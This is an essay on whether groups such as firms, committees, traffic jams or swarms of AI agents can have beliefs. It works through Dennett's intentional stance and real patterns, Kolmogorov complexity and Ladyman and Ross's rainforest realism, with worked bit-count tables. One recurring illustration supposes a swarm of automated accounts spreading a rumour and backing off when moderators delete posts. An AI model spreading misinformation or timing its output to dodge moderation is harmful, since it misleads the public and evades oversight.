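# Real patterns and collective belief: when does describing a traffic jam, a crowd or a group of AI agents as a believer compress its behaviour?

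## The charge that collective belief comes too cheap, and the reply from compression

Collective belief is belief that people attribute to a group, such as a firm, a committee, a government or a crowd. Newspapers report, for example, that the Federal Reserve believes interest rates should stay low, and readers understand this without asking which individuals believe it. Philosophers disagree about whether such sentences are ever literally true. The same question arises for groups of AI agents, which are programs that act on their own and influence one another through messages or a shared environment.

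On some accounts, a system has beliefs if treating it as a believer predicts its behaviour well. Critics object that almost any group meets this standard. One reply uses a measure from information theory, the length of a description in bits, to determine which groups merit being described as believers.

### Three ways of predicting a system

The prediction view owes most to the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) begins with two accounts of belief that people usually consider incompatible. On the first, whether a person has a particular belief is an internal matter, like whether they have a particular virus, and a good enough examination would settle it. On the second, it is like whether the person has style or talent, and the answer depends on the questioner's interests. Dennett drew on both, holding that belief is objective but that an observer can detect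 it only by adopting a certain strategy of prediction and seeing how well it works.

Dennett calls that strategy the intentional stance and compares it with two others. An observer who takes the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from its physical makeup, the forces acting on it and the laws of physics. Chemists do this with exotic materials, and cooks do it when they predict what will happen to a pot left on the burner. An observer who takes the design stance ignores the physical details and assumes that the thing will behave as it was designed to. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its face, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. This works only if the clock is functioning properly, and he notes that predicting what a clock filled with liquid helium will do requires a return to the physical stance.

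An observer who takes the intentional stance ignores the details of the design as well. The observer treats the object as a rational agent, works out what beliefs and desires it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further its goals based on its beliefs. Dennett's rule for beliefs is to attribute all the truths that bear on the system's interests and that its experience has made available. Someone who watched another person load a gun, for example, knows that the gun is loaded, and only an outlandish story would persuade us otherwise. False beliefs need a special history, which usually starts from true ones. A man might believe a falsehood because he believes, correctly, that Jones told him so, that Jones is clever and that Jones had no wish to deceive him. The observer also starts by assuming that the agent is ideally rational, and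 revises this downward as needed.

The intentional stance gives coarse predictions. It cannot predict a stock trader's exact orders, though we may use it to be quite sure that the trader will not buy utilities today. In a typical chess position, it narrows a large number of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen reasonable ones.

Interpretivism is the view that to have beliefs is to be well interpreted from the intentional stance. Dennett defines a believer as a system "whose behavior is reliably and voluminously predictable via the intentional strategy". Such a system has a particular belief when the most predictive interpretation of it includes that belief. The definition does not refer to brains, consciousness or sentences stored in the head. Dennett thought that a system as versatile as a person must have very elaborate internal machinery, but he treated the nature of that machinery as a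 separate, empirical question.

Robert Nozick, another American philosopher, objected that Martians who were good enough physicists could predict every human movement from the motions of particles, without using the intentional stance. Our status as believers would then seem to be a product of our own ignorance. Dennett answered that the Martians would be missing something objective, and he illustrated this with a prediction contest between a Martian and an Earthling. The Earthling hears Mrs Gardner's side of a telephone call in her kitchen and learns that the caller is coming home within the hour, is bringing the boss to dinner and should pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon stop on the drive and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only by calculating an enormous number of physical interactions,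 including the car's braking at an intersection five miles from the house. Both are right, but the Earthling needed far less information, and the idea of compression builds on that difference.

### From persons to groups

The definition concerns only behaviour, so it does not restrict belief to single organisms. Tollefsen (2002), in *Organizations as true believers*, applied it to firms and armed forces. Suppose that petrol prices rise. If we assume that the Ford Motor Company is rational, wants to avoid losing money on its large vehicles, and believes people buy fewer of them when fuel is expensive, we can predict that it will discount them. Similarly, an observer can treat a navy's published rules of engagement as its point of view, and explain why it fires on some ships by saying that it believed they were hostile. In the abstract of *Interpreting Organizations*, Tollefsen adds that the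 method should succeed because organisations have a rational point of view of their own, from which deliberation proceeds and to which authority and responsibility attach.

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue similarly in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. *Redundant Group Agency* (Moen 2019) quotes their claim that shifting attention from a collection of members to the group "parallels the move" from the physical stance to the intentional one. In both cases, the observer stops tracking the parts and interprets the whole.

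But List and Pettit require more than loose predictability. On their account, an agent's beliefs must respond to the facts, its attitudes must be consistent with one another, and it must be able to act on them. A group meets the last condition by having members who act on its behalf. Moen explains that a group under a dictator does not count as an agent in its own right, because its attitudes are the dictator's.

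The argument for collective belief then runs as follows.

1. To have beliefs is to be a system whose behaviour an observer can reliably predict from the intentional stance.
2. An observer can reliably predict the behaviour of some groups from the intentional stance.
3. So some groups have beliefs.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject at least one premise. Other accounts make sense of group talk without granting beliefs to groups. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* describes two. One is instrumentalism, which holds that such talk is a useful fiction and strictly false. But we hold companies legally responsible for what they do and penalise them for it, which seems to presuppose that they have real intentions. The attributions also predict and explain what groups do, which is some evidence that they aren't simply false,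 although false theories sometimes predict well too.

Summative accounts fit ordinary speech better. On the simplest of them, a group believes something if and only if all or most of its members do. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argued that this is wrong. Every member of a philosophy department might privately think that eating meat is immoral but keep quiet for fear of the others' reaction, and we would hardly say that the department thinks so. Requiring members to know one another's opinions does not save the account. Suppose that a company's dress-code committee and its telephone committee happen to have the same members, all of whom openly disapprove of spandex at work. It still seems that only the dress-code committee has a view on spandex. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives the opposite case, in which politicians under pressure from their constituents vote for a ban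 that none of them personally favours.

An interpretivist can handle all of these cases by looking at what the group does. The dress-code committee issues rules about clothing, the telephone committee does not, and the politicians pass the ban. This advantage explains much of the appeal of the three-step argument, but the argument's second premise is still disputed. Moen argues that strategic voting by members can spoil the predictions, and Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, contrasts List and Pettit's conception with an evolutionary account of how individuals come to align their intentions.

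### The charge of cheapness

Another objection is that, although we can predict some groups by treating them as believers, we can predict far too many other things the same way. Lecterns and thermostats are the standard examples. Dennett adds one from an electrician, who told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking second-best paths, so you can protect a water pump by making a better path more obvious to the lightning. The advice is usable, but few people would conclude that lightning has beliefs about which path to take.

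Groups offer plenty of cases like this. On a crowded motorway, cars pull away from the front of a jam while others join at the back, so the jam moves against the flow of traffic. An observer could say that the jam wants to move upstream and believes that upstream is to the west, and from this correctly predict that it will be further west in ten minutes. Similarly, if a swarm of a thousand automated accounts repeats a rumour on a social network, an observer could say that the swarm thinks the rumour is true, and from this correctly predict that it will still be spreading the rumour tomorrow. If successful prediction is enough for belief, the jam and the swarm are believers just as much as Ford is, and the claim that Ford has beliefs is true but hardly worth making.

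The two attributions fail for different reasons. With the jam, the observer watched the movement and then picked a desire to match. If the jam had stood still, the observer could have picked a desire to stay put. Anyone free to choose the beliefs and desires afterwards can fit them to any behaviour, so the fit is no evidence that the jam has them. With the swarm, the observer may have made the attribution in good faith and in advance. But each account may simply repost whatever the accounts it follows posted most often in the past hour. In that case, stating that rule would give the same predictions as saying what the swarm "thinks", and the word would add nothing to them.

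Dennett saw both problems. He disqualified the lectern because the intentional stance gives us no predictive power that we did not already have, and because we tailored its beliefs and desires to fit. This seems right, but it leaves open who "we" are. Moen sets a stronger condition, that the stance must give predictive power no other strategy can provide. If that means no other strategy even in principle, human beings fail too, since Nozick's Martians can predict us without the stance. If it means no other strategy that is practical for the observer, the same machine is a believer for a layman and not for an engineer. Dennett himself thought it intolerable that having beliefs should depend on how clever the observer is. So the interpretivist needs a condition that is stricter than predictive success and does not vary with the observer's cleverness.

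### The reply

The length of a description is a promising candidate. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, proposed that a pattern in some data is real if there is a description of the data shorter than the item-by-item record, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". The philosophers Don Ross and James Ladyman later built a stricter version of this idea into what they call rainforest realism, the view that the objects of all the sciences, at every scale, exist if they are real patterns. Applied to groups, the reply to the charge of cheapness is this:

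*An observer may attribute beliefs to a group only if a description of its behaviour in terms of beliefs and goals, with the exceptions counted in, takes fewer bits than the rival descriptions of the same behaviour.*

Each belief or desire that an observer attributes to the traffic jam after the fact takes bits to state. If every new movement requires another one, the description becomes as long as the record itself. For the swarm, we have to compare the attribution of belief with the rule about reposting, and the attribution fails if the rule is shorter and just as accurate. Whether a shorter description exists does not depend on whether a particular observer is clever enough to find it.

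The words "of the same behaviour" matter in the Martian example. The Earthling's prediction is about a car, two people and a bottle, and leaves out the positions of the particles. A fair comparison counts the bits the Earthling and the Martian each need to predict that same coarse fact, and the Martian needs vastly more.

The reply gives a necessary condition for collective belief, but leaves open whether that condition is also sufficient and which rival descriptions belong in the comparison. Defenders of collective belief need to answer both questions.

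### Counting the bits

A bit is the amount of information that settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. Reporting whether a committee member voted yes or no takes one bit if both votes were equally likely. Reporting which of eight equally likely members chaired the meeting takes three bits, since 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

The bit map of a data set records every item individually, without using any regularity to shorten the record. For the swarm of 1,000 accounts, the bit map for a given day has a 1 for each account that endorses the rumour and a 0 for each that does not. It is 1,000 bits long whether the accounts all agree or are in complete disarray.

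The Kolmogorov complexity of a string S, written K(S), is the length of the shortest program that outputs S. If every account endorses the rumour, S is a row of a thousand 1s, and a program that amounts to "print 1 a thousand times" will output it in perhaps a few dozen bits. If each account had decided by tossing a fair coin, there would almost certainly be no program much shorter than S itself. Dennett adopts the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, under which a series is random if no description much shorter than the series will reproduce it.

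The value of K(S) depends on the programming language, though switching languages changes it by no more than a fixed amount, whatever the string. No general procedure can compute K(S). An investigator can prove that it is at most a certain number of bits by exhibiting a program of that length that produces S, but cannot in general prove that no shorter program exists. In practice, people therefore compare the shortest descriptions they have found.

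K(S|T) is the length of the shortest program that outputs S when given T as input. Let T be Monday's record of the coin-tossing accounts, and suppose that on Tuesday every account reverses its position. Tuesday's record S looks just as random as Monday's, and K(S) is about 1,000 bits. But a program given T only has to swap the 0s and 1s, so K(S|T) is tiny. If the two records were unrelated, K(S|T) would be about as large as K(S). The measure is useful for finding how much a new description of a group adds to an existing one.

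Real groups seldom follow a rule exactly, so a practical description has two parts, a model and a list of the exceptions to it. Its code length is the sum of the two. Suppose that the model is "every account endorses the rumour" and that 50 of the 1,000 accounts do not. One could list the position of each exception at about 10 bits apiece, since ten bits can distinguish 1,024 positions, for a total of 500 bits. This is wasteful, because the order of the list carries no information that anyone needs. An efficient code for n items with an error rate of p needs only about n × H(p) bits, where

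H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The formula comes from a basic result of information theory. The best code uses −log₂ q bits for an event of probability q, so rarer events need more bits. With an error rate of 5%, each exception takes 4.32 bits and each account that follows the rule takes 0.07. The average, weighted by frequency, is 0.286 bits per account, or 286 bits for the whole swarm. If the rule takes 100 bits to write down, the totals for different numbers of exceptions are as follows.

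| Exceptions among 1,000 accounts | H(p) | Bits for exceptions | Total with a 100-bit rule | Bits saved over the bit map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.081 | 81 | 181 | 819 |
| 50 | 0.286 | 286 | 386 | 614 |
| 100 | 0.469 | 469 | 569 | 431 |
| 250 | 0.811 | 811 | 911 | 89 |
| 500 | 1.000 | 1,000 | 1,100 | −100 |

Listing the exceptions quickly uses up the bits that a rule saves. If this rule is right three times out of four, it saves less than a tenth of the bit map, and at about 32% exceptions it saves nothing. The formula also assumes that the exceptions fall at random. If all 50 dissenting accounts ran on the same software, a description that mentioned the software could be shorter.

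The compression gain of a description is the number of bits it saves over a named rival on the same data. Suppose that describing the swarm as believing the rumour and wanting others to believe it takes 100 bits for the model, and that listing its 50 exceptions brings the total to 386. The rule about reposting takes 70 bits and has the same 50 exceptions, for a total of 356. The belief description then saves 614 bits over the bit map, which takes 1,000, but needs 30 more than the reposting rule. Anyone who compared it only with the bit map would count the swarm as a believer as easily as before.

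With other data, the belief description could be the shorter one. Some accounts might drop the rumour for a while whenever moderators start deleting posts, and the belief description might capture this while the reposting rule does not. If the reposting rule then had 200 exceptions, its total would rise to 792 bits, and the belief description, still at 386 bits, would have a gain of 406 bits over it.

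## Dennett's test: a pattern is real if it shortens the description

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett asked whether beliefs really exist. He thought most philosophers allow only two answers, that beliefs are as real as viruses or as unreal as banshees. He preferred to compare them to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point, so nobody will find one by taking an object apart, but it is useful in physics. For contrast, Dennett invented the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he has ever lost, which is just as well defined but useless. To explain what makes some abstractions worth taking seriously, he started with a simpler case than belief, a printed grid of dots.

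### Six frames of dots

Dennett wrote a program that prints ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones along each row. This makes five black squares with white gaps between them, a pattern he calls bar code. The program also adds noise by printing some dots in the wrong colour at random. He printed six frames, labelled A to F, that differ only in the amount of noise.

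Bedau and Humphreys reprint the paper in *Emergence* (2008). The noise rates below are those of the paper's six frames. Each frame's bit map is 900 bits long. Dennett gives no other totals, but the number of bits needed to list the exceptions can be calculated using the formula H(p). The table assumes that stating the bar-code rule takes 50 bits.

| Frame | Noise | Bits for exceptions | Total with a 50-bit rule | Bits saved over the bit map |
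|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 73 | 123 | 777 |
| B | 10% | 422 | 472 | 428 |
| A and C | 25% | 730 | 780 | 120 |
| E | 33% | 823 | 873 | 27 |
| F | 50% | 900 | 950 | −50 |

In frame F, listing the exceptions alone takes as many bits as the bit map, so describing the frame as bar code saves nothing. Dennett therefore rejects the idea that F contains a hidden bar code pattern, even though the same program printed all six frames. He argues that a pattern is by definition something an observer could in principle recognise, and he uses the length of the shortest description to define "in principle", so how a frame was produced does not affect whether it contains a pattern.

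A pattern can also be real even if a particular observer doesn't notice it. If we cut the 900 bits of frame B into groups of four and wrote each group as a single digit in base 16, hardly anyone could tell the result from a random series. But the digits would encode the same data, so the pattern would still shorten the description by the same amount.

A detail in Dennett's footnotes makes it harder to cheat the test by giving data a short name. Sending just the letter "F" doesn't transmit frame F in a few bits, because the receiver would need a code that covers every possible frame of 900 dots, and the names in a code that general are as long as the bit maps. Similarly, an observer who coins a special desire to stand for everything a traffic jam did last Tuesday hasn't shortened the description, because the definition of that desire has to include everything the jam did.

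The second is that a computer's "random" numbers come from a short program, and anyone who has the program can regenerate them. If Dennett had printed a much larger frame F, the program and its settings would have been far shorter than the bit map. That frame would therefore contain a real pattern, though not bar code. Even if one description is no shorter than the bit map, another may be.

### Three attitudes to noise

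Dennett describes three attitudes we take towards noise. Sometimes we want every detail, so the pattern in frame A is bar code with exceptions at dots 7, 8, 11 and so on. Sometimes we care how much noise there is but not where it falls, so frames A and C show the same pattern, bar code with 25% noise. Sometimes we ignore the noise or try to remove it, as a copy-editor does with misspellings, so the pattern in frame A is just bar code.

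These attitudes lead to very different bit counts. On the assumption above, frame A takes 780 bits if we want every detail, but little more than 50 if we want only the pattern and the noise rate. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a review of Dennett's essay collection of that name, notes that randomness is easy to compress if one only wants to reproduce its statistics. For example, one can model coin tossing by tossing a coin. By that standard even frame F has a very short description, "toss a coin for each dot", although this description doesn't help predict any of the dots. So comparing a description with the bit map makes sense only if both have to reproduce the same details.

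### Jones, Brown and the price of accuracy

Dennett then imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses bar code and expects to be wrong about a third of the time, as in frame E. Brown has found a further regularity in what Jones treats as noise, so his rule is much more complicated but wrong only 5% of the time. Brown tells Jones that bar code is a mere appearance. Jones replies that he is getting rich by betting on it, whereas an illusion would have left him broke.

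If both stake one dollar per bet at even odds, Jones makes $34 on 100 bets, winning 67 and losing 33, and Brown makes $90. But if Jones can place three bets in the time Brown needs to calculate one, Jones makes $102 while Brown makes $90. Dennett concludes that both patterns are real, and that there may be no basis for calling one bettor right and the other wrong.

Dennett says the choice between a simple rule with many errors and a complicated rule with few depends on how quickly we can use each rule, how dangerous mistakes are and how much effort we can spare. Evolution and culture have made many of these choices for us. In an example he borrows from the philosopher William Wimsatt, an insect-eating bird tracks individual insects, while an anteater averages over an area full of ants. Scientists make such choices too, such as when they use Newton's mechanics where Einstein's would be more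 accurate.

Part of this trade-off is arithmetic. At a 5% error rate, the exceptions in a 900-dot frame take 258 bits, compared with 823 for bar code in frame E. Brown's refinement therefore shortens the total as long as it adds fewer than 565 bits to the rule. If his whole rule takes 300 bits, his total is 558 and Jones's is 873. The other part depends on who is using the rule and for what. Gładziejewski (2025) draws a similar distinction in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest image*. How far a given program compresses the data is an objective fact, but an agent's goals and limits determine how much detail it can do without and how much computation it can carry out.

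So Brown's description can be shorter than Jones's even when Jones makes more money. Dennett's test can't be used to choose between them, because both descriptions are shorter than the bit map.

### From cells to a chess player

Dennett uses the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway, to move from patterns of dots to something closer to an agent. The game runs on a grid of square cells, each of which is on or off. At each tick, every cell updates according to how many of its eight neighbours are on. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, it is on at the next tick. Otherwise, it is off. Anyone who knows the state of the whole grid can therefore use the physical stance to predict its future without error, by applying this rule repeatedly.

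Some arrangements of cells behave like objects. The best known is the glider, a group of five cells that reappears after four ticks, shifted one cell diagonally. Nothing in the grid actually moves, since cells only turn on and off, but an observer who tracks gliders can predict where one will be in 400 ticks without calculating the ticks in between. The description is also shorter. On a grid of 10,000 cells, it takes about 60 bits to list which five are on. Once the observer has defined a glider, it takes only about 17 bits to give its position, heading and stage in the cycle. Debris may hit the glider and destroy it, so predictions at this level need a clause such as "provided nothing gets in the way".

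Gliders and similar objects can serve as machine parts. Dennett reports a proof that one could in principle use them to build a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation. The writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing version would take about 10 trillion cells. With cells a millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across. Such a machine could run a chess program and play against itself.

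An observer who knows this can ignore the gliders and follow the symbols and states of the computer, or ignore those too and follow the chess. From the intentional stance, the observer works out the best move for White and predicts that the machine will make it. The board takes about 256 bits to describe, at four bits for each of its 64 squares, compared with 10 trillion for the grid. The total must also include the bits needed to translate between cells and chess moves. In return for the saving, the observer risks a wrong prediction, because the chess program may play badly or debris may break the computer in the middle of the game.

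Dennett calls the scale of this compression "stupendous". He compares the effort of finding a good move in one's head with that of calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks. But this is a saving in calculation, which code length doesn't measure. The physical description of the grid is also very short compared with the full record of what happens. For a grid of 10,000 cells over 1,000 ticks, the bit map takes 10 million bits, but the starting grid and the rule, which together take little more than 10,000 bits, are enough to reproduce it. The chess description is shorter than the physical one because it predicts only the moves, and so can leave out almost everything about the starting grid.

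### Why Dennett concludes that beliefs are real

Dennett thinks the savings are just as large with people. If you throw a brick at someone, it is easy to predict that they will duck, but it would be hopeless to predict this by tracing the light from the brick to the eye and then the signals from nerve to nerve. Talk of beliefs and desires gives reliable predictions from very little information, so it must describe a pattern in behaviour. For Dennett, this is all it takes for beliefs to be real. He calls this view mild realism and defends it against philosophers who are more realist about beliefs than he is and those who are less so.

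Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the same pattern shows up inside the head, as sentences in a language of thought. If he was right, it is hard to see how a committee could have beliefs, since it has no brain of its own. Dennett answered with a second set of frames. He began with black dots scattered most densely around five evenly spaced centres, so that the dark areas had no clear edges. A program then repeatedly picked a strip three dots high at random and changed the whole strip to its majority colour. Edges gradually appeared, and the result looked much like bar code, although no step had laid down ten black dots followed by ten white. Some edges fall a dot too early or too late, so close inspection would reveal the difference, but it can still be reasonable to describe the frame as bar code.

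Brons (2019), in *Patterns, Noise, and Beliefs*, distinguishes noise that disturbs an existing signal from noise that is there from the start, like the hiss in a sound recording. Dennett's program started from a clean bar code when it made the original six frames, but Brons argues that the analogy works only if we think of the noise as hiss. On this reading, we begin with the frame, and the bar code is an idealisation that we see in it. If the pattern had been there first, there would be little point in asking whether it was really there.

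Richard Rorty held that the pattern is only in the eyes of the beholders. Dennett suggests that Rorty would have to attribute the apparent success of belief talk to mutual encouragement among those who use it. Dennett replies that astrologers also encourage one another, but nobody has ever got rich by betting on astrological patterns, only by selling them to others.

Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to find a much better pattern, after which people would give up talk of beliefs. Dennett grants that this might happen but thinks it unlikely, because a description of every neuron would be accurate but too cumbersome to use. He could have made the stronger reply that his test requires only that a description be shorter than the bit map, so belief talk would still pass if neuroscience found a better one.

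### Two interpretations of Ella

Patterns in belief can overlap just as patterns in dots can. Dennett imagines that Jones and Brown each interpret a woman called Ella. Their accounts of her beliefs and desires agree in outline but differ in detail, and some of their predictions differ too. In the most serious case, Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she will not.

Over many predictions, Brown and Jones will sometimes both be right and sometimes both be wrong. When they disagree, sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones is. If there is no regularity in these results that either man could use to improve his account, Dennett argues, no further fact determines which of them has described Ella's real beliefs. This holds even if she does kill herself. Jones can count his failure as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether Ella would order steak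 or lobster. Evidence from her last moments might favour Brown, but both men had agreed to ignore such details.

The philosopher Donald Davidson accepted that two interpretations of a person can be equally good, but compared them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which express the same temperature in different numbers. Dennett thinks this comparison understates the disagreement, because Jones and Brown make different predictions, while a temperature in Fahrenheit can always be converted to Celsius.

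Some interpretations are still wrong. If an interpreter has to explain a failed prediction by saying that Ella mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates, and then has to invent a reason for her mistake, the interpretation is failing. Each such excuse adds bits to the model. Two interpretations can tie only if both remain short and have few exceptions.

In *True Believers*, Dennett had already allowed for such ties, but he thought they hardly matter in practice for human beings. He cites the computer scientist John McCarthy's comparison with code-breaking, in which a longer coded message is less likely to have two unrelated solutions. An interpreter has much less behaviour to work with for a committee that has made ten decisions than for a person, so ties seem more likely for the committee.

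### The Martians again

If an observer may choose between patterns, Nozick's objection that his Martians could do without the intentional stance becomes more pressing. *Dennett and the Intentional Stance* traces the objection to Dennett's requirement that the stance be necessary for predicting a believer, which he used to exclude the lectern.

Dennett uses another example to explain what the Martians miss. They predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and every vibration of his vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. But the broker could have placed the order in countless other ways, and so could countless other people, with the same effect on the market. Dennett compares this to spark plugs. Someone who does not realise that many different devices would fit the socket and do the same job has not understood the engine. If the Martians do not see what all the ways of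 ordering the shares have in common, they have missed a real pattern, however good their predictions are.

An audience member in Oxford pointed out to Dennett that the Martians could also compute what the Earthling in the prediction contest would say. Dennett agreed, but thought they would still be baffled that a machine with so little information about the car could produce a true sentence about its arrival. He added that Martians who make predictions and communicate must regard themselves as having beliefs, so they already have the concept and have only failed to apply it to us.

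I think this reply answers the charge that beliefs are a product of our ignorance, since the pattern is there whether or not anyone needs it. But it doesn't show that the Martians would get any prediction wrong. Maraguat (2010), in *Dennett y el realismo fisicista*, accepts the reply but considers it incomplete. A critic could grant that the pattern is objective and still insist that only the physical things that display it are fully real. Maraguat thinks Dennett should add that physical and chemical patterns are no more objective than intentional ones. For instance, many different movements of atoms would count as rusting, and an observer who tracked only the particular movements would miss that pattern too.

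### Rivals other than the bit map

Dennett's test is weak when we apply it to groups, because any description that improves on the bit map counts as describing a real pattern. Several descriptions can easily pass, as an example from Gładziejewski shows. He takes the 16-bit string 0110111001101110 and considers the model "repeat 01101111 twice". The model takes 8 bits, if we ignore the instruction to repeat, and gets two digits wrong. He adds one bit for each error, for a total of 10 bits, compared with 16 for the bit map. But the string is exactly 01101110 repeated twice, so a model of the same length has no errors and a total of 8 bits. Both models describe real patterns by Dennett's test, even though the first is of no use to anyone who knows the second.

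In his paper, Dennett requires a description in terms of beliefs to be shorter than the bit map, but he does not say which other descriptions it has to beat. The swarm's belief in the rumour therefore passes his test, even though the reposting rule is a shorter description. Ladyman and Ross later added conditions that exclude some patterns of this kind.

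## Rainforest realism: stricter conditions on real patterns, and their critics

Dennett was mainly interested in belief, but Don Ross wanted to use real patterns to explain what it is for anything to exist. He proposed this theory in *Rainforest Realism* (2000) and developed it with James Ladyman in their 2007 book, *Every Thing Must Go*. The name "rainforest realism" alludes to the philosopher W. V. Quine, Dennett's teacher, who held that what exists is whatever our best overall scientific theory refers to. Quine thought this theory would refer only to physical objects and sets of them, which makes the world look like a desert. Ross and Ladyman wanted to include viruses, prices and whatever else the sciences successfully study.

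In *Patterns All The Way Up*, Ladyman argues that a philosopher who believed only in the objects of the final theory of physics would have nothing to believe in yet, because physicists agree that their most fundamental theories are incomplete. Most of physics also deals with things that are not fundamental. Ladyman proposes instead that "to be is to be a real pattern". His chapter appears in *Dennett's Real Patterns in Science and Nature*, a 2026 collection that Tyler Millhouse, Stephen Petersen and Ross edited for MIT Press.

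On this view, a committee is no less real than its members for consisting of them. Electrons have to qualify as real patterns too, and there may be no bottom level. So a great deal depends on the test for being a real pattern, and Ladyman and Ross thought Dennett's was too lenient. According to McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, they wanted to avoid two of its consequences. It would greatly increase the number of real patterns, and it would make what is real depend on how much noise an observer will tolerate, as it seemed to for Jones and Brown.

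### The definition, condition by condition

Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, quote the definition from the 2007 book and explain its terms. It has two clauses, but the second contains two conditions, so there are three in all. A pattern is real if and only if:

1. it is projectible;
2. it has a model that carries information about some pattern D, in an encoding with less logical depth than the bit map of D; and
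3. no physically possible device could project D by computing information about another real pattern that has less logical depth than this one.

One thing projects another if one can compute the second from the first. For example, an astronomer who knows the positions and velocities of the planets today can compute where Mars will be next year. A pattern is projectible if it supports such calculations for many cases that nobody has observed yet. Ladyman and Ross require many cases to exclude a machine that contains only the rule "given this input, produce that output". Suñé and Martínez doubt that this is enough, because one could join all the inputs into one long input and all the outputs into one long output, and the same trivial rule would connect them. They require instead that a very short program do the computing, which excludes a long look-up table.

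Requiring projectibility guards against fitting beliefs to a group after the fact. Suppose a committee decides ten proposals by tossing a coin, and an observer tries 1,000 theories about its beliefs to find one that fits all ten votes. There are 1,024 possible records, so if the theories are unrelated to one another, the observer has about a 62% chance of finding one that fits. But a theory found this way will predict the eleventh vote no better than a guess. It also doesn't compress the votes, because it takes about ten bits to specify which of the 1,000 theories fits, and the bit map of the votes is only ten bits long.

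The logical depth of a string is the number of steps its shortest program takes to output it, whereas its Kolmogorov complexity is the length of that program. A record of a thousand coin tosses is complex but shallow, because its shortest program simply prints it. In the Game of Life, a short program can produce an intricate arrangement of cells, but it may have to run for thousands of ticks to do so. Depth therefore captures the calculation saved in Dennett's chess example.

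The two measures can also rank the same descriptions differently. The starting grid and the rule are shorter than a full record of the game, but a computer needs more steps to run the rule than to copy out the record. Suñé and Martínez consider depth an unusual choice and restate the definition in terms of K, as most of the literature does. K is also the relevant measure for the reply to the charge that real patterns are too easy to come by.

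The phrase "physically possible device" limits what counts as a prediction. Ladyman and Ross require that a real pattern be projectible from a perspective that physics would allow someone to occupy. Ladyman explains that anyone who predicts a system is part of the same world as that system, needs some channel through which information can arrive, and cannot model themselves completely. Physics therefore sets the limit, and it does not vary with the observer's cleverness, which is what the interpretivist wanted.

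The third condition is meant to exclude redundant patterns. Ladyman and Ross want to count as real all and only the patterns that someone would need in order to reconstruct the data in full. Suñé and Martínez express this using mutual information, I(D:P) = K(D) − K(D|P), which is the number of bits that knowing P saves when describing D. In their version, P is real if there is a data set D such that

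- I(D:P) > 0, and
- there is no Q for which K(D|Q) = 0 and K(Q) < K(P).

Here K(D|Q) = 0 means that Q projects D, give or take a few bits. So P qualifies by carrying some information about D, but only a pattern that reproduces all of D can disqualify it. Partial information is enough for P because a good pattern need not determine all the data. For example, geneticists study CpG islands, which are stretches of DNA where a particular pair of letters is unusually common, though nobody could reconstruct a genome just from knowing where these islands are. Q has to reproduce all of D because otherwise any short scrap of information about D would disqualify longer patterns that carry far more.

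### Existence at a scale

Ladyman and Ross also hold that what exists is relative to scale. Ladyman lists several kinds of scale, including length, time, the number of parts and the number of interactions between them. A gas in a container may have some 10²³ degrees of freedom, or independent ways for its parts to vary, but the gas laws describe it fairly well using three. Under Boyle's law, for example, pressure is inversely proportional to volume at a fixed temperature, though this holds only approximately and only if the volume changes slowly. Just a few particles in a vast container would not form anything like an ideal gas. Yet the best vacuum anyone has made on Earth is denser than the gases that astrophysicists study, so whether a region contains a gas depends on the scale at which we describe it.

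This is not a return to the view that what exists depends on the observer, because although the investigator chooses the question, the world determines which descriptions will answer it. Ladyman quotes the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who called a body a particle if it is so small that the distances between its parts don't matter for the investigation. By this standard, a planet can be a particle. But no choice of purpose would make classical mechanics useful for describing the behaviour of electrons.

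Groups are relative to scale in the same way. Three cars on an empty road are not a traffic jam, however slowly they move. A parliament may follow a steady policy over a year, though someone watching for an hour would see only an argument. So when someone says that a group has a belief, it is reasonable to ask over what period and among how many members that is supposed to hold.

Most real patterns in science are also lossy, meaning that we can recover the underlying details from them only approximately. The gas laws, for example, don't specify where any particular molecule is. Ladyman thinks the Game of Life is misleading on this point, because its patterns lose no detail and it has a privileged bottom level, the grid, which fixes everything else. He adds that its cells don't genuinely interact, whereas the parts of an organism or an economy do.

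### A pattern that is half noise

Suñé and Martínez found that the definition does not exclude redundant patterns. They start with three random strings, A1, A2 and A3, each 200 MB long, and join them into a 600 MB string A. The data set D is two copies of A, 1,200 MB in total, but K(D) is only about 600 MB. They then make a string Q by adding 200 MB of new random digits, unrelated to D, to A1.

A program of about 54 bytes can reproduce D from A by printing A twice. Reproducing D from A1 also requires A2 and A3, which together take up about 400 MB. Q is no more useful than A1, since the program has to discard Q's second half and then proceed as it would with A1.

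| String | Length | Still needed to output D | Information about D | Real under the 2007 definition? | Real after the repair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 MB | 54 bytes | about 600 MB | yes | yes |
| A1 | 200 MB | about 400 MB | about 200 MB | yes | yes |
| Q | 400 MB | about 400 MB | about 200 MB | yes | no |

Q passes because it carries information about D and no shorter string can reproduce all of D, which takes at least 600 MB. Any string that carries information about D and is shorter than K(D) will pass. One can therefore make as many redundant versions of a real pattern as one likes by adding noise to it.

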